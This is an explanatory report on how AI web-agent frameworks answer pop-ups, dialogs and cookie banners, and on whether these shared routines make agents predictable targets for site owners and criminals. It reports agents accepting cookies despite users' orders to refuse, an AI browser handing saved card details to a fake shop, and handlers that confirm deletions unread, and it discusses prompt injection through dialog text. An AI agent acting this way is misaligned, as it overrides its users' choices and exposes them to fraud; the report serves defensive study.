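# Shared routines in AI agent frameworks as predictable targets for attackers

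## What are shared routines, and why might attackers want them?

A web agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in a web browser to finish a task set by a person in ordinary language, such as booking a flight or filling in a job application. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes web agents from chatbots that can fetch and read a web page but cannot click or type on it. Developers often build agents on an agent framework, which is reusable software that connects a model to a browser and supplies default behaviour. The open-source framework Browser Use, for example, runs with whichever language model the developer picks.

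Websites interrupt agents with cookie banners, pop-ups, login prompts, warnings and error messages. Agent frameworks, and the software they are built on, include standard responses to many of these interruptions. A response that many agents take from the same source is a shared routine. Shared routines save each developer from solving the same small problem again. But one web page may then get the same reaction from many agents whose owners have nothing else in common, so an attacker who has studied the routine once could predict what all of them will do.

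### The agent's cycle, and what breaks it

Ersoy and colleagues reviewed the papers, documentation and available source code of popular web agents and found a common cycle of observing, planning and acting. The framework observes by collecting a screenshot, the page's HTML or its accessibility tree (a shortened version of the page that browsers generate for assistive technology) and keeping only the relevant parts. It plans by putting the result into a prompt with the user's goal and standing instructions, and the model returns the next action. It acts by passing that action to a browser-automation library such as Playwright or Selenium, which clicks and types. The cycle then repeats on the changed page until the model judges the task complete or, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) adds, the agent can make no more progress or decides to stop. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data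 Quality Control* (2026) describes the same loop in an agent that fills in online surveys.

Suppose an agent's task is to cancel a hotel booking. The hotel's site opens with a cookie banner, and when the agent presses the cancel button, the browser shows an "Are you sure?" box. Both interrupt the cycle, but at different points.

The cookie banner is part of the page, so it appears in the screenshot and the code, and the model can take account of it. The problem is mainly that the banner may cover the button the agent needs. People who write automated website tests have long had the same problem. Grafana, which makes software for such tests, warns in its documentation that an overlapping banner can make a button unclickable, and advises testers to close or accept the banner first.

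The "Are you sure?" box is a JavaScript dialog. These dialogs come in four kinds: an alert, which only gives notice; a confirm dialog, which offers OK and Cancel; a prompt, which asks for text; and a warning before the user leaves a page. The browser draws the box outside the page's content. Chrome for Developers' *Chromium policy on JavaScript dialogs* explains that the browser's JavaScript engine has to pause until it gets an answer. This delays a person by a second or two, but it can end an agent's run. Nous Research's *Browser CDP Supervisor*, which documents a component of the company's Hermes agent, notes that without special supervision the agent cannot tell that a dialog is open, and its next actions hang or return obscure errors. The agent's cycle has then failed at the observing stage, so the model has nothing to plan with.

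That is why developers automate the answer. The makers of agent-browser, a browser tool for agents, added automatic handling because the tool would otherwise hang until a human stepped in. By default, Nous Research's software lets the model answer the dialog, but dismisses it after 300 seconds without an answer so that a faulty agent does not stall forever.

### Four places an answer can come from

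An agent's response to an interruption can originate in four places, and from the outside they may be hard to tell apart.

| Source | Cookie banner | "Are you sure?" dialog | Same answer every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver default: what the browser-automation library does if nobody tells it otherwise | None, since the banner is ordinary page content | The library presses Cancel | Yes |
| Handler: framework code that answers by a fixed rule, often without asking the model | Code closes any banner that it detects | Code presses OK | Yes |
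| Prompt rule: a sentence in the framework's standing instructions to the model | "Accept or close cookie banners" | "Ask the user before cancelling anything" | No, only likely |
| Model habit: what the model tends to do without any rule, as a result of its training | The model clicks "Accept all" | The model picks OK or Cancel, if the question reaches it | No, only likely |

The driver default in the table is real. According to Playwright's *Dialogs*, the library dismisses every dialog automatically unless the developer has registered code to handle it. In the hotel example, the booking would stay in place, whatever the model had intended. A version of Browser Use instead accepts every alert, confirm dialog and prompt at once, "to unblock the browser", without input from the model, so the cancellation would go through. Each program responds the same way every time until somebody changes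 the code or a setting.

When several layers of software could answer a dialog, the fastest one determines the response. Nous Research found that Browserbase, a hosted browser service, dismisses dialogs within about ten milliseconds, before the Hermes software can respond in the ordinary way. Nous Research's engineers had to build a workaround so that the model could answer at all. A developer's careful policy for dialogs can therefore have no effect. Developers can also leave the decision to the model. In Playwright's tools for agents, no other tool will run while a dialog is open, and the model must either accept or dismiss it.

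Rules written in a prompt are less binding. In early 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the standing instructions of Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time, and Willison published parts of them in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. They told the model to ask the user for confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, including purchases and deletions. A model that followed this rule would have checked with the user before cancelling the hotel, but nothing forces a model to follow it. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), which proposes a standard way for websites to tell agents what they may do, concedes that natural-language guidance cannot guarantee compliance.

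Model habits show up most clearly when researchers keep everything else fixed. In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), three models ran on the same framework and met a cookie banner that they could have ignored. GPT-4o accepted it in none of ten trials, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted it in all ten. These models are now old, but the result still shows that the difference came from the model, since the framework was the same. Ten acceptances in ten trials don't establish a fixed rule, because a model that accepts three times in four would produce such a run about once in eighteen attempts. Larger experiments can estimate these rates more precisely and separate habit from instruction. *Invisible Consent* reports 24,120 cookie-banner trials on Browser Use, with six models and three sets of instructions.

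### Who would want to predict the answer

Two different parties might gain from knowing what an agent will do. One is the owner of an ordinary commercial website, who may want visitors to accept tracking or subscribe. The usual tool is the dark pattern, an interface design that steers users into choices they did not intend. Ersoy and colleagues give the example of a pop-up with a large blue button that starts a free trial and a tiny "x" that closes it, and point out that an agent might subscribe without its user ever finding out. Site owners and advertisers put dark patterns in place mostly with people in mind. A 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer protection networks, cited by Ersoy and colleagues, found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of the websites and apps it sampled.

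The other party is a criminal, who wants money, passwords or control of the agent. Criminals can use dark patterns too, but research on attacks against agents has concentrated on prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in content the agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An attack on a shared routine might not need such text, because it would rely on the agent doing what its developers built it to do.

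*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues on web content designed to manipulate agents, makes a similar distinction. It describes commercial actors who want agents to endorse products and criminals who want private data. It also includes states that want to spread disinformation. These different aims affect what counts as evidence that a routine is exploitable. A banner that regularly collects consent from agents shows that a website can exploit a routine, but it is weak evidence that a thief could.

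### Five conditions

The case for alarm is easy to put in one line. Guardio's *Scamlexity*, a 2025 article by a company that sells protection against online scams, argues that scammers no longer need to trick millions of different people because "they only need to break one AI model", after which the same trick works again and again. For shared routines, that claim depends on five conditions:

1. Many agents share the routine.
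2. The routine's response is predictable.
3. The attacker can recognise an agent that uses it.
4. The attacker can turn the response to harm.
5. Reaching many agents repays the effort.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold.

The most visible evidence is that agents share software and models. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* reports that most agents rely on browser-automation software such as Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer. Routines can also pass from one product to the next. *LegalWebAgent* (2025), an agent that helps people with legal tasks, builds on Browser Use, which was then built on Playwright. The browser agent in *AgentScope 1.0* (2025) uses Playwright's tools for agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that almost all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. It describes this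 reliance as creating potential "single points of failure".

Security researchers call a population of systems a monoculture when the systems are so alike that one flaw affects most of them. The typical danger is correlated failure, in which systems fail together because they share a cause. Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes that today's mass attacks on a given target, such as those by worms or botnets, typically all fail or all succeed. But systems that share parts may still behave differently, because any developer can override Playwright's default, as Browser Use's code does. Outsiders also cannot check which routines many products share, since 23 of the 30 in the index are fully closed and their code cannot be read.

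How predictable an agent's answer is depends on which of the four sources supplies it. In an experiment that fits poorly with Guardio's own slogan, the company's researchers built a fake shop and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy a watch there. Over several runs, Comet sometimes refused, sometimes asked the human to complete the checkout, and sometimes handed over the saved card details. Handing over the details even some of the time is bad for the user, but an attacker could not count on it the way they could count on a handler that accepts every dialog.

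The third condition, recognition, is usually called fingerprinting, which means identifying a visitor's software from its technical traits or behaviour. Some agents make this unnecessary. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents they studied publish stable identifiers and network addresses that websites can use to verify them. Six others present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections, so a site would need some other sign to single them out.

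The harm from answering a dialog automatically depends on what the answer commits the user to. Pressing OK on an alert usually commits them to nothing. The developers of agent-browser made this distinction. According to the note on their change, *Add auto-dismissal for alert and beforeunload dialogs*, the software answers alerts and leave-page warnings automatically, but leaves confirm dialogs and prompts to the agent so that it makes deliberate choices about destructive actions. Predictable framework behaviour can be dangerous. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) exploited it in three real web agents, although that behaviour was not a response to an interruption.

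The last condition is that an attack must be profitable on average. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper from Microsoft, distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many users they hit, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. A shared routine appeals to attackers because it could make attacks on agents scalable. But a scalable attack still has to earn more than it costs. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), also from Microsoft, gives the example of a dog's name, which may open an occasional bank account, although finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many attacks that work in a particular case are unprofitable on average for the same reason. A criminal has to bring agents to a page and then get something valuable out of enough of the visits. A website owner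 who wants consent to cookies already has the visitors and has already paid for the banner, so even a very small gain per agent may be enough.

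## What do agent frameworks do when a page interrupts them?

Agent frameworks handle JavaScript dialogs differently. When the hotel's site in the earlier example shows its "Are you sure?" box, one framework presses OK, another presses Cancel, and several wait for the model to choose. Some have also changed their behavior between releases. An attacker who knows one framework's rule can therefore predict what agents on that version will do, but not agents in general.

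Dialogs are still the best place to look for shared routines, because developers have to choose a response to them in advance, and anyone can read that choice in the code of open-source projects.

### Different answers to the same dialog

By default, Playwright presses Cancel on any dialog a page opens. A developer who replaces this default has to supply code that answers each dialog. If the code only records the message, the click that opened the dialog never finishes. The first example in Playwright's documentation avoids this by accepting every dialog. *The Dialog Object*, a documentation page for WebdriverIO, another browser-automation tool, describes the same behavior.

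Playwright MCP, the edition of Playwright made for agents, lets the model decide how to answer a dialog. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) Until the model answers, blocked tools return the dialog's type and message, so the model reads the question before answering. One example in Playwright's documentation is a dialog asking whether the user really wants to delete something. The documentation gives the commands for OK and Cancel without recommending either. It doesn't specify a version, but Browser Use's *browser-harness 0.1.14* (2026) reports a test of Playwright MCP 0.0.83 in October 2026.

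*Superpowers Chrome v2.1.0* (2026) announced a similar design for another browser tool in May. Before that, a page that opened an alert while loading blocked every later action until a person closed the alert. Now the agent's next action fails with a notice containing the dialog's text and buttons.

The rule that agent-browser automatically handles only alerts and leave-page warnings arrived in version 0.23.1, through a change of 29 March 2026 titled *Add auto-dismissal for alert and beforeunload dialogs*. The developers' reason was that these two types rarely need a decision from the user. That is clearer for alerts than for leave-page warnings, since someone halfway through an application form may lose the work by leaving. But pressing Cancel keeps the agent on the page it is trying to leave. The developers noticed that their first draft would have closed the dialogs without anyone seeing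 the messages, so they added a log entry with each dialog's type and text.

By default, Hermes waits up to 300 seconds for the model to respond to a dialog, but developers can set it to dismiss or accept every dialog immediately. Nous Research suggests accepting them all for tasks in which the agent needs to leave pages cleanly. That setting applies to the whole task, with no exceptions for single dialogs, so a developer who picks it to get past leave-page warnings also accepts every confirm dialog. The model can still find out afterwards, because Hermes keeps a list of up to 20 recently closed dialogs and labels each with what closed it.

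The Browser Use handler that accepted everything is harder to date. Its code communicates directly with Chrome, and Browser Use switched to that approach in August 2025, according to a newsletter by the company TinyFish. The handler is therefore probably from then or later.

| Software | Version and date | Default treatment of dialogs | What answers "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright | Current documentation, no version given | Dismisses all of them | A fixed rule: Cancel |
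| Playwright MCP | 0.0.83 in October 2026 | Other tools stop until the model answers | The model |
| Browser Use 0.x | Probably August 2025 or later | Accepts alerts, confirm dialogs and prompts | A fixed rule: OK |
| agent-browser | 0.23.1, 29 March 2026 | Accepts alerts and leave-page warnings, leaves the others open | The model |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Current documentation, no version given | Waits for the model, dismisses after 300 seconds | The model, or Cancel if it gives no answer |
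| *Superpowers Chrome v2.1.0* | 2.1.0, May 2026 | Other page actions stop until the model answers | The model |

Only two of the six frameworks give a fixed answer to a confirm dialog; one accepts it and the other dismisses it. The entries also go out of date quickly; agent-browser (2026), for example, had reached version 0.40.0 by 27 October.

Developers can also adopt a routine by copying it from documentation. Browserbase's hosted browsers dismiss dialogs by default, but its documentation includes a snippet that replaces a page's dialog functions before the page loads. With the snippet, the boxes never appear and every confirm dialog counts as a yes, which reverses the default. derekmeegan's *Add browse dialog command for auto-handling JS dialogs* proposes a command for Stagehand, another browser framework, with settings to accept all dialogs, dismiss them all, or leave them alone.

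### Inside the old Browser Use handler

Browser Use called its dialog handler a watchdog. Browser Use's code describes watchdogs as components that monitor the browser and automatically register the functions that respond to events. The one for dialogs, in the version that Browser Use built on direct control of Chrome, worked like this:

1. When a new tab opened, the handler registered with Chrome for notice of any dialog in that tab.
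2. When a dialog opened, Chrome sent the handler its type, its message and the page's address.
3. The handler wrote a log entry with the type and the beginning of the message. The entry already stated that the handler was accepting the dialog.
4. The handler announced the dialog to the rest of the framework. A comment in the code explains that this let tests observe it.
5. The handler sent Chrome the command to accept.

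A second piece of code responds to the announcement in step 4 by pausing briefly and sending the same command. Neither piece checks the dialog's type or wording. The answer is OK whether the box reports a saved file or asks about deleting an account, and a prompt gets an OK with no text. The message goes into a log that a developer might read later.

A confirm dialog protects people by making them decide twice. Suppose agents press a delete button 1,000 times, 20 of them by mistake. If reading the "Are you sure?" box prevents three in four of those mistakes, five wrong deletions still go through. A handler that accepts every dialog lets all 20 through. A driver default that cancels every dialog stops all 20, but it also blocks the 980 deletions that users wanted.

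This example involves no attacker, only an agent that misreads a page or clicks the wrong row of a list. The site's developers had added a confirmation step, but their page received the same reply as if a person had read the question and pressed OK. The AI Agent Index's entry for *Browser Use* lists "None" under decisions that require the user's approval, so the user was not guaranteed a say either.

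However, the handler is of limited use to an attacker. The answer to a dialog goes only to the page that opened it, and a hostile page can run its own code without permission. Accepting a dialog has consequences mainly on honest sites, because they wait for the answer before acting. On those sites, the handler removes the last check on an agent that has already made an error or been misled. A commercial site might benefit more directly by recording the automatic yes as the user's agreement, though whether such a record would hold up is a legal question.

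### Defaults written for software tests

These defaults come from software testing, where answering a question without reading it makes more sense. WebDriver is the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) standard for controlling a browser from a separate program. A draft of the standard, W3C's *WebDriver* (2017), lists its main purpose as letting web authors write tests.

The standard's default is also to press Cancel, except on leave-page warnings. Servo, an open-source browser engine, implements the standard's steps one by one in *user_prompt.rs*. If the tester has set no rule, the code accepts leave-page warnings silently and dismisses every other dialog "with notify", which means the command that ran into the dialog fails with an error containing the dialog's text. makandra's *How to configure Selenium WebDriver to not automatically close alerts* describes the same behaviour in Selenium, calls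 it impractical in some cases, and recommends switching the automatic answer off.

By default, Playwright and WebDriver both press Cancel, but WebDriver also returns an error. If an agent framework passes that error to its model, the model has evidence that the hotel's page opened a confirmation dialog. After a silent dismissal, the model has to infer from the next screenshot that the booking is still there. It might try to cancel again or wrongly tell the user that the room is cancelled.

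Companies that sell testing software present automatic answers to pop-ups as a convenience. mabl's *Automatic popup dismissal* explains that the feature keeps tests running when pop-ups appear unpredictably. The feature handles browser dialogs and, in tests run on mabl's servers, unexpected pop-ups inside the page that block the test's target.

As TinyFish points out, the author of a test knows the page and the expected result in advance. Testers can usually restore their data too, so a wrong answer to a dialog leads to a failed test and some lost time. When an agent visits a stranger's website, the site's owner chooses when a dialog appears and what it says. Any booking the agent makes is real, and the user may not be watching. The framework still answers the dialog for the user, using a rule that testers adopted to keep their scripts from hanging.

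No fixed answer is safe for every question. Cancel is usually the cautious choice, but the site's owner decides what it means. If the hotel's box asks "Keep this booking?", pressing Cancel could give up the room, even if the hotel meant no harm.

How often these fixed rules matter depends on how many sites still use JavaScript dialogs for important decisions. Google's Chromium team has advised against them for years. In Chrome for Developers' *History of JavaScript dialogs*, the team writes that they are commonly used to harm users and recommends confirmation windows built into the page instead. Driver defaults and dialog handlers don't act on those windows, so on sites that follow the advice, the model chooses the response.

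### Prompt rules about pop-ups

For interruptions inside the page, a framework can include a rule in the model's prompt. In one project's prompt file, the rule is to handle pop-ups and cookies "by accepting or closing them". It appears under navigation and error handling and treats a banner as an obstacle to the task, much like a page that has not finished loading. The rule doesn't mention refusing. It also allows the model to either accept or close a subscription offer, so the choice still depends on the model's habits, even though the results are very different.

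The same file includes an instruction for the model to act through a tool called "browser_use", so the rule was evidently circulating among people building on Browser Use. One file is not enough to determine how many other projects include the sentence.

Agents are more likely to share rules when the framework supplies them. According to the introductory file of a late 0.x version, Browser Use automatically gave every agent the framework's standing instructions, even when the developer changed models. Developers could add to or replace these instructions, but those who only typed in a task all got the same wording. Different models can still follow the same instruction differently.

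Some prompt rules exist because of gaps in the code. Superpowers Chrome's instructions used to warn the model not to trigger dialogs, since one dialog would block the connection. *Superpowers Chrome v2.1.0* notes that the warning became unnecessary once the tool could report dialogs to the model. Until then, agents using the tool shared an instruction to avoid certain buttons, and perhaps a habit of doing so.

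### How many agents share a framework?

Adoption figures are patchy, and the most visible ones measure popularity rather than use. Browser Use's website displayed a count of 119,000 stars in late 2026. Stars are bookmarks on GitHub, a site where many developers publish code. Many people who star a project never run it, and a company with thousands of agents may not have starred it at all. For Browser Harness, a newer tool from the same company, one directory's copy of Browser Use's *browser-harness* shows 17,327 stars. Another, Browser Use's *browser-harness* (2026), shows 18,600 stars and 484 installations through that directory. Most users probably install the tool some other way, so the installation count is too low by an unknown amount.

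Code reused in other products is better evidence of sharing. The framework Agent Zero used Browser Use's agent as its built-in browser before replacing it with one that runs directly on Playwright. Such a swap can change the answer to a confirm dialog from OK to Cancel, even if nobody considered dialogs when making it. Browser Use also offers a command-line tool that lets other companies' agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, use a browser, and it built a driver for all 31 actions in the browser toolset that Anthropic provides for Claude. An agent's brand name is therefore a poor guide to which dialog routine it has.

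One test suggests that performance gives developers little reason to settle on a single browser tool. In October 2026 Browser Use tested GPT-6 Luna with four browser tools, running each combination once on 100 tasks. On a scale of 0 to 100, Browser Harness scored 60.4, Playwright MCP 60.0, Chrome DevTools MCP 61.0 and agent-browser 56.3. All the differences from Browser Harness were small enough to be due to chance. Browser Use makes one of the tools, but it did not report a win for itself. The tasks were not chosen to test dialogs, and all four tools drove the same hosted browser, so the scores cannot show which dialog policy works best.

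Even agents on the same framework may run different code. The release list in *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026) shows roughly 140 releases of Browser Use before version 1.0, including trial versions, over two years. A flaw in one release affects the agents that still run it, which may be a small or large share of the framework's users.

### The redesign in Browser Use 1.0

Browser Use released version 1.0 on 10 November 2026, two weeks after the last 0.x release. In the earlier design, the model chose from a menu of actions such as clicking and typing, while watchdogs handled problems in the background. In version 1.0, the model writes Python code to control Chrome, and the framework runs the code and returns the output to the model. Zunic, a co-founder of the company, says "the whole agent" consists of the model, a place to run its code and a connection to Chrome.

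Browser Use had argued for this all year. *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks* said that 99% of the work is in the model and that developers' abstractions constrain what the model has learned. The title refers to an argument from machine learning that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-written knowledge. In April 2026, Zunic applied the argument to watchdogs in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*. The team had listed ten ways a Chrome tab can crash and built watchdogs to catch them. It then had to keep each handler up to date with Chrome's internals. Zunic wrote that a model with direct access to Chrome "already knows what to do" because it has seen thousands of discussions of such crashes in training, so it could read the error, reconnect and try again.

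Zunic gives impressive examples of recovery. In one, the agent noticed in the middle of a task that the developers had forgotten to include a function for uploading files, and wrote one. But handling a confirm dialog is a different problem from recovering from a crash. After a crash, the goal is obviously to get the page back, and the model can see whether it has succeeded. The right answer to an "Are you sure?" box depends on what the user wants, which the model can't determine from its knowledge of Chrome.

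The new version's handling of dialogs is only partly documented. The description of version 1.0.8 does not mention them and refers developers who are upgrading to separate migration notes. The clearest statement of intent is in *Show HN*, the announcement of Browser Harness, which has since become the engine inside Browser Use. *Show HN* says that a model that knows Chrome's control interface well enough can "dismiss the alert when it appears", so developers need not code for such cases. The standing instructions in Browser Use's *browser-harness* contain no fixed rule for dialogs. They refer the model to 18 short guides, one of them on dialogs, for when it gets stuck. They do still tell it to stop and ask at most login pages. These sources suggest that the model is now supposed to answer dialogs itself, although the engine may still have some default response.

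In June 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents SDK improves browser automation, code execution, and recovery* also announced a browser tool for which the model writes code "instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions". Hermes works this way too, but Nous Research's *Browser Automation* lists a separate tool for answering dialogs, with the 300-second limit as a backstop. Developers can therefore let a model write its own browser code and still keep a dialog policy.

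### Has uniformity moved from the handler to the model?

Some of the predictability has probably moved from a shared handler to a shared model and hosting service. In the late 0.x version, Browser Use's starter program named an OpenAI model, with Browser Use's own model and hosted browser as options. In version 1.0.8, the shortest working program names neither a model nor a browser. It runs on BU 4.0, a model the company offers through its own gateway, in a browser the company hosts. Developers can still choose another model, but those who keep the defaults share both. The wider concentration on a few model families, which a later section discusses, adds to this predictability.

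Unlike the old handler, a shared model can respond differently to different dialogs. Every agent might accept a dialog that asks about saving a draft and refuse one that asks about deleting an account, which would serve users better than a rule that presses OK on both. But if the model has a strong tendency to press OK so that it can continue its task, it would be nearly as predictable as the handler. It would also be harder to correct, because changing a tendency learned in training is harder than editing a line of code. No published experiment seems to have measured how models answer confirm dialogs in the new design, so it is unclear which description fits better.

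The change also introduces a security risk. The old handler ignored the message in the dialog, so nothing a stranger wrote there could influence its answer. A model that reads the message usually answers better than the old rule, which was always wrong in certain cases, but a stranger could try to manipulate it through prompt injection.

Agents that consult the guide to dialogs also share its text, so it may work as a prompt rule when they get stuck. Agents can save and reuse the helper functions they write, so one that once wrote a function to accept dialogs could end up with its own handler, which would differ from one installation to the next. Agents would then be less alike, but their behavior would also be harder to check.

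The old handler also remains in use. Zunic advises developers to pin their programs to an exact version of Browser Use, so that a faulty release cannot reach them unnoticed. This is sensible, but it also keeps improvements out. A program pinned to the release that accepts every dialog will keep doing so until its developer upgrades, and upgrading to 1.0 means adapting the program to a different design.

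## How do agents answer cookie consent banners?

Agents usually accept cookies. In the largest published experiment, six models did so in about 85% of the trials in which they made a choice. The model decides how to answer a banner unless the framework includes a handler, so banners are a good test of whether models from different companies follow the same routine.

### What banner design does to people

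EU law requires websites to get consent before storing or reading cookies that the service does not strictly need, such as those that track visitors for advertising. Many site owners get their banner from a consent management platform, a supplier whose software displays the banner, records the visitor's choice and sends it to advertising systems. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined five of these platforms, which together held about 58% of the market. They collected 680 banner designs from the UK's 10,000 most visited websites, and only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers set based on European law.

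Banner suppliers let customers change the design, so two sites with the same supplier can have quite different banners. But an agent that visits hundreds of sites will keep seeing variations on a few templates. When a supplier changes its template, the consent question changes on a large part of the web.

Nouwens and colleagues also showed eight common designs to 40 people. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed controls on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice blocked the page or sat at its edge had no effect on consent.

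Forty people is a small sample, and a later study found a weaker effect. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) had 563 US internet users install a browser extension that showed them one of six banner designs, chosen at random, whenever they reached a new site. On a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on websites the researchers had assigned and 61% of the time during their own browsing. Hiding the refusal button cut refusals during their own browsing from 14% to about 5%, but acceptance rose by only 5 percentage points because some people closed the banner or picked individual types of cookie instead. Changes in color and order changed acceptance by less than 4 percentage points.

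Website owners seem to expect color to have a larger effect than that. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the 500 top German websites, in which 86% of the sites that offered a refusal button visually nudged visitors to accept. It also cites a 2024 Bitkom Research survey in which only 24% of about 1,000 internet users said they accept all cookies. People may accept more often than they admit, or Americans may differ from the people Bitkom asked. Either way, a substantial minority refuses when refusing is easy, so an agent that always accepts will often accept cookies its user would have refused.

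### An experiment with 24,120 trials

In *Invisible Consent* (CHI 2026), Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues tested how agents respond to the same kinds of design. The title is their term for a decision about cookies that an agent makes without its user noticing. They built mock websites that opened with a consent box blocking the page, and gave agents four kinds of task to do there, such as checking the weather or shopping. All the agents ran on Browser Use. The researchers tested six models, nine banner designs and three instruction conditions: no extra instruction, an order to deny all cookies, and a task framed as an emergency.

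Without extra instructions, agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they explicitly answered the banner (5,213 of 6,169). When told to deny all cookies, they still accepted them in 14.4% (917 of 6,351).

Without instructions, all six models accepted cookies most of the time. Acceptance ranged from 70.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 98.0% for GPT-4o-mini, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 88.1% and two Google models at 85.2% and 90.0%. A website owner could therefore have predicted that an agent would probably accept, even without knowing which model it used.

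The models differed much more in how often they followed the instruction to refuse cookies. GPT-4o-mini accepted them in 46.7% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 25.6%, while the other four models ranged from 1.8% to 8.0%. The overall rate of 14.4% therefore doesn't describe any single model well. More capable models did not always follow the instruction more reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke it more than nine times as often as the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

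The results by banner design, under the researchers' own names for the designs, were as follows.

| Banner design | Accepted with no instruction | Accepted despite the order to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No Decline | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Pre-checked | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative Language | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Highlighted Accept | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Tricolor | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| Control | 92.0% | 5.2% |
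| Invisible Label | 90.1% | 4.6% |
| Highlighted Decline | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Consequence Banner | 24.6% | 2.8% |

### Does the banner matter more than the model?

In *Invisible Consent*, the banner's design predicted the answers of agents without instructions much better than the underlying model did. The paper measures both associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when a factor does not help predict the outcome, to 1, when it determines the outcome completely. V was 0.257 for the model and 0.640 for the banner design. Because an agent either accepted or did not, squaring V gives the share of the variation in answers that each factor accounts for, about 7% for the model and 41% for the design.

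But this large effect comes almost entirely from the last two rows of the table. In the other seven designs, acceptance stayed between 90% and 100%. Calculated from the published percentages, and assuming equally many trials per design, V is roughly 0.65 for all nine designs and 0.17 for those seven, which is lower than the V for the model.

A website owner who wants consent has no reason to highlight the refusal button or to use the Consequence Banner, which the researchers class as favorable to privacy. *Invisible Consent* concludes that dark patterns built for humans also work on agents, but they have little room to increase acceptance among agents without instructions. Of those that answer the control banner, 92% already accept, so a dark pattern can raise acceptance by at most eight percentage points.

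Dark patterns made a bigger difference when the user had asked the agent to refuse cookies. Acceptance then rose from 5.2% on the control banner to 13.6% with a highlighted accept button and 37.3% with pre-checked boxes.

Agents may also respond more strongly than people to a design that favors refusal. Highlighting the decline button lowered agents' acceptance by 30 points compared with the control. When Farronato and colleagues put the refusal button first for people, refusals rose by about 2 points in ordinary browsing. The experiments tested different design changes and differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence. If agents do respond more strongly, a supplier could change many agents' answers by changing the emphasis in its template, without altering any agent's code.

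### Weak points in the 84.5%

The percentages leave out trials in which the agent never explicitly answered the banner. If the researchers divided the 24,120 trials evenly among the three instruction conditions, each had 8,040, and about 1,870 of the trials without instructions (23%) were left out. Some of those agents may have crashed or run out of steps, and others may have done the task without answering. If no agent accepted in the omitted trials, the acceptance rate without instructions would fall to 65%, about the rate Farronato and colleagues found for people, so the experiment does not firmly establish that agents accept more often than people do.

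The No Decline banner has no refusal button, so the 100% acceptance rate on it also isn't evidence of what agents prefer. Agents told to refuse did avoid accepting in just over half of their counted trials on this banner, so some other response must have been possible. If each design had the same number of trials, leaving this one out lowers the overall acceptance rates only slightly, to roughly 82% without instructions and 10.5% with the order to refuse.

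It is also unclear how much of the acceptance is a model habit. "No extra instruction" presumably means the user's request said nothing about privacy. If Browser Use's standing instructions included a line about getting past pop-ups, part of the 84.5% would come from all six models following that line. To separate habit from instruction, researchers would have to run the same models on another framework or without the standing instructions.

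The websites were mock-ups, and their banners blocked the page. On a real site, an agent can often ignore the banner, and some do. *Machine-Readable Ads*, a 2025 experiment, tested both kinds of banner on GPT-4o and two other models. When the banner was at the bottom of the page, GPT-4o never accepted it and the other two models always did. When the banner blocked the page, GPT-4o accepted in eight of ten trials, twice after first trying other routes, and the other two models accepted in all ten. The main reason GPT-4o never accepted the first banner was therefore that it could avoid it, rather than any reluctance to accept.

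Every banner in that experiment had an "Accept All" button on the first screen, but the button to refuse everything appeared only after a further step. No agent took that step in any of the 90 trials. The models were only summarizing a news article, and looking for privacy settings would have added steps the task didn't require.

The third banner in *Machine-Readable Ads* used sensational language and conflicting claims to press for acceptance, and none of the three models accepted it in ten trials each. This seems to contradict *Invisible Consent*, a larger experiment in which agents accepted the Manipulative Language banner 98.6% of the time. Thirty trials without an acceptance would be practically impossible at that rate, so the difference is not chance. The experiments used different models, but the wording is the more likely explanation. *Machine-Readable Ads* made the deception fairly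 obvious on purpose, to see whether the models would notice. Crude pressure may alert a model, while agents accept a banner with milder pressure as often as an ordinary one. Neither experiment gradually varied the strength of the language, so nobody knows where the change occurs.

### Newer models on real websites

The models in both experiments are out of date. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) includes somewhat newer ones but examines a different question, whether an agent can manage privacy and security settings when that is the whole task. The researchers wrote 200 task instances for 28 live websites and ran eight models on a Selenium-based framework. Twenty-four of the tasks concerned cookies and tracking, such as turning off advertising cookies while keeping functional ones.

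Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 19 of the 24 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 18, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model across all 200 tasks, completed 16. GPT-5.1 completed 10. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which users can run on their own machines, completed two.

In a second version of the tasks, the request also explained where to find the setting. Gemini 3 Pro rose to 18, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 14 and GPT-5-mini fell from 11 to 3. Chance probably explains part of the change, since each model made only one attempt per task in each version and it seems unlikely that directions would make the task harder.

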